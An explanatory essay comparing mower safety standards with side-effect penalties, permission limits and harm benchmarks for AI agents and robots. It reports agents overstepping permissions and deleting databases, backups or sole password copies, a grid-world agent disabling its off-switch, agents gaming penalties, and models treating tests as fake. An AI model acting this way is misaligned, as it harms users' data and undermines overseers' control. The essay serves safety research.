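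In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about what people value. In five grid worlds, the agent had to avoid, for example, jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person and disabling its own off-switch. As few as five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, probably because breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve at once, including goals nobody thought of.

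The simplest version of the agent failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing now, but an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so the two options scored almost equally well on the auxiliary goals. Versions that forecast several steps ahead can detect the difference.

λ also has a sharp limit in these worlds. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scaling term, so a goal worth 1 point brings 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing.

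Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and disturbing green ones counted as a side effect. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images the agent collected while moving at random. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

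| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The attainable-utility penalty reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more in two of the tasks where little changed on its own. In the task with random new cells, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The attainable-utility agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough. Because its penalty acts on what the agent has learned, it does not prevent serious mistakes during training.

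Krakovna and colleagues returned to the problem in 2020 and proposed rewarding an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete some unknown future task. Calculating this reward exactly eliminated side effects and interference in the grid worlds where the calculation could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest, which had three boxes and three coins. An approximate version cut side effects in that world from 3 per episode to about 1, which is still well short of guaranteeing that the agent avoids them.

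### Objections to a general penalty

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) question each part of the formula. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway, since the car would probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that, with this baseline, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed and been ruined anyway if the agent had done nothing.

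The stepwise baseline also removes good reasons to clean up. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues go back to comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues reply that this can also bring back the harmful kind of undoing, in which the agent reverses the point of its task. They regard the problem as unsolved.

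The size of a change is also a poor measure of how bad it is, which is a more damaging problem in practice. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one still favors the toxic reaction. Attainable utility can be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones if the auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but someone has to write those goals down correctly.

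Finding λ by trial is also risky. A designer might start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to work. The useful range can be so narrow that one step takes the agent from idle to dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the Q-values with scoring functions of any kind. This is a real improvement on guessing, but a guarantee on the rate still allows single disasters, and it can cover only outcomes that the chosen measure classes as undesirable.

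### Naming what the agent must protect

None of these papers discusses lawnmowers, so what follows about applying mower rules to agents is inference. The four-state lawn strongly supports one lesson, that a penalty protects only what the model represents. A designer who leaves animals out of the model has made the same decision as a committee that builds no test probe for them, but is less likely to notice it.

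For the robot benchmark in *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator, such as a microwave door about to close on a cat. They took the hazards largely from a British housing-safety system and an international guide on child safety, but found that both list only injuries to people. They added property damage from home-insurance surveys and pet poisoning from a veterinary source, but had to add the other hazards to kittens and puppies themselves. They left out hazards such as chemical burns and gas leaks because objects in the simulator have no temperature or contents, so an agent could pass every scene without being tested on those hazards.

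For agents that work with software, it might be easier to list what the agent may change than whom it must protect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies the authorised changes for each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program counts every other change as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. This includes harm to things nobody thought to protect, as long as the tools record it.

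Eleven language models completed 89.2% of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate of unauthorised changes was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and 8.4% on the others. One ambiguous request was to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask which one the user meant. Among the models, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

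Unauthorised changes are not always harmful, and people disagree about some of them. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 of the changes they reviewed and agreed with the program on 72. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowered the overall rate to 7.6%. The models tested are also older than the best now available, so the differences between types of task are more useful than the exact rates.

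Spelling out the limits seems to help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent had permission to do. The agent overstepped its permissions in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. Judging by the reported p-value, the two versions gave different results on only 13 tasks, but removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points with every underlying model they compared. Users rarely write such statements, so the product would have to include them.

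### Choosing what to measure

Mower standards use a bumper force or an artificial foot as a proxy for a person. Agent developers have often used task completion as a proxy for good behaviour, but this measure misses a lot of damage.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured harm by agents in 150 programming tasks. Each task has one automatic test for whether the agent did the job and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and does not add them again when it runs a second time. An agent solved this by emptying the original file, which removed the user's data from its original place.

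| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without the harm. The researchers used AI models to reword tasks until a weaker agent completed the job and caused harm, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 examples, so these figures do not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. People who checked a sample of 25 judged 21 valid, so some of the "harm" may be reasonable behaviour. The benchmark does show that agents with a high completion rate can still cause a great deal of damage.

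Robotics researchers have also started to measure task success and safety separately. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts recordings of household robots into four groups, according to whether the robot did its job and whether it acted safely. A robot that puts a cup on the shelf after knocking into something counts as an unsafe success.

Testing whether an agent can name a danger is also not enough to show that it will avoid it. Chang and colleagues asked twelve vision-language models, which process both images and text, whether carrying out an instruction in a scene would be risky. Ten of them recognised the risk in more than 87% of the dangerous cases. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In the microwave example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned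 to keep clear of the cat but still hit it.

In about half of the harmful episodes, the models never mentioned the victim or the hazard. They did particularly poorly on poisoning, with harmful outcomes in 61.1% of episodes involving actions such as leaving medicine within a child's reach. Most mower tests would catch this kind of failure, because the laboratory checks whether the blade reaches the foot, regardless of how the software labels it.

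No task in the dangerous scenes could be finished safely, so the right response was always to decline. This makes the results clear but leaves out the more common situation in which a robot should move the cat's bowl, wait, or close the door more slowly.

A separate monitor might catch what the controlling model misses, but current models would make weak monitors. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether three vision-language models could tell if a robot was clear of its surroundings, touching something or about to collide. The best model scored 56% on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. The models were worse at recognising collisions with objects than danger to people.

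### Limiting the damage when detection fails

Some mower rules protect people and animals even if the machine doesn't detect them. The casing keeps feet away from the blades, and limits on force and energy apply to anything the mower hits. A side-effect penalty doesn't protect an animal that the software fails to detect, because that animal adds nothing to the agent's estimate of the damage.

Even partial detection may not be enough. If the mower's software on the four-state lawn estimates a 1% chance that an animal is in the next strip, the expected penalty for cutting the strip is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If skipping the strip would reduce the reward by 0.1, the mower will cut it unless β is above 20. A mower standard's force limit, by contrast, does not depend on how much grass is left to cut.

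The closest equivalent for a software agent is a limit on what it can do without permission. Qu and colleagues compared four programming agents across 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model it used. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product. The products differ in other ways too, but a gap that large suggests permission rules can matter more than the choice of model.

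*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a trial on 115 tasks in which a policy of confirming changes with the user cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some users will also turn off an agent's questions, for the same reason that mower owners disable a blade control, a problem the American regulator worried about in 1979.

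Backups limit damage without having to detect anything, if the agent cannot reach them. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent erased a company's live database along with a backup stored on the same volume. In one of their own scenarios, a user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder, and three of the four agents deleted an old file that held the only copy of some passwords.

These cases suggest putting the strictest limits on actions that nobody can undo. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a similar ranking for unintended harm by agents that operate computers. On its scale from 0 to 100, closing an application by mistake rates 50, and deleting critical files or leaking confidential data rates 100. Relative reachability would also penalize deleting the files heavily. It would penalize the leak only if the model had a variable for who has read the data, since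 the data is still in place.

### Testing with something switched off

Laboratories test mowers with faults in their circuits and service robots with their obstacle sensors disconnected. Qu and colleagues similarly run agents with the automatic permission check disabled, which shows how the agents behave without it. Removing the statement of permissions serves the same purpose. Claude Code would have received a perfect score if the test had always included the statement.

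They also test each scenario before accepting it. They run three scripted agents through it, one cautious, one moderate and one reckless, and reject it unless the reckless agent sets off more of the scenario's traps than the cautious one. A mower laboratory could add a similarly simple check by running a deliberately unsafe mower at its artificial foot.

A robot can also cause little harm because it is incompetent. Chang and colleagues tested robot-control models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. The models almost never refused a dangerous instruction, and they caused little harm only because they could seldom carry one out. After training on harmless demonstrations, they completed more of the 12 safe control scenes but also did more damage. Similarly, a mower would pass a foot test if its wheels slipped and it could not climb onto the test foot, but that would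 not show that it was safe.

An agent may also behave differently if it treats the test as fake. In early trials, models often called the baby in the simulator a doll before acting on it, so the researchers told them that everything in the images was real. An artificial foot triggers a bumper whether or not it looks like a foot, but an agent that recognises a dummy can pass or fail for reasons that would not apply in a home.

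### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot's bumper detects a leg because the leg pushes against it. Deleting or emptying a file usually causes no error, so a software agent gets no comparable signal at the moment of harm unless someone has built one, for example by making the system reject changes outside an approved folder.

A mower also works inside a boundary and can overshoot it only slightly. An agent with access to email can affect anyone with an address, and cutting the power won't recall a sent message. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the workspace. The models also overstepped about twice as often when a task involved linked records or several tools as when the target was isolated or the main risk was an outside recipient. Restricting an agent to one tool would help, but much of its value comes from working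 across several.

Stopping is also less reliable as a safeguard. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, just as a humanoid may fall when it loses power. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly doing nothing is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The designer has to work out a safe way to stop for each task, and may have to let the agent finish a dangerous step first.

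Mower standards can limit harm by limiting energy, since a light, slow machine can't hit very hard. For a more general agent, the harm an action can do has little to do with the effort it takes. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings. But they noted that a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes would count as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

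They also found that an agent might lower its penalty by destroying a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A mower can't manipulate its safety rule this way. Its bumper may be badly designed, but the mower does not search for movements that let the blades reach a foot without triggering the bumper. An agent that learns to maximise its reward will find such movements if they exist and increase its reward enough, so its designers have to test whether it can exploit the penalty as well as whether it avoids the side effects.
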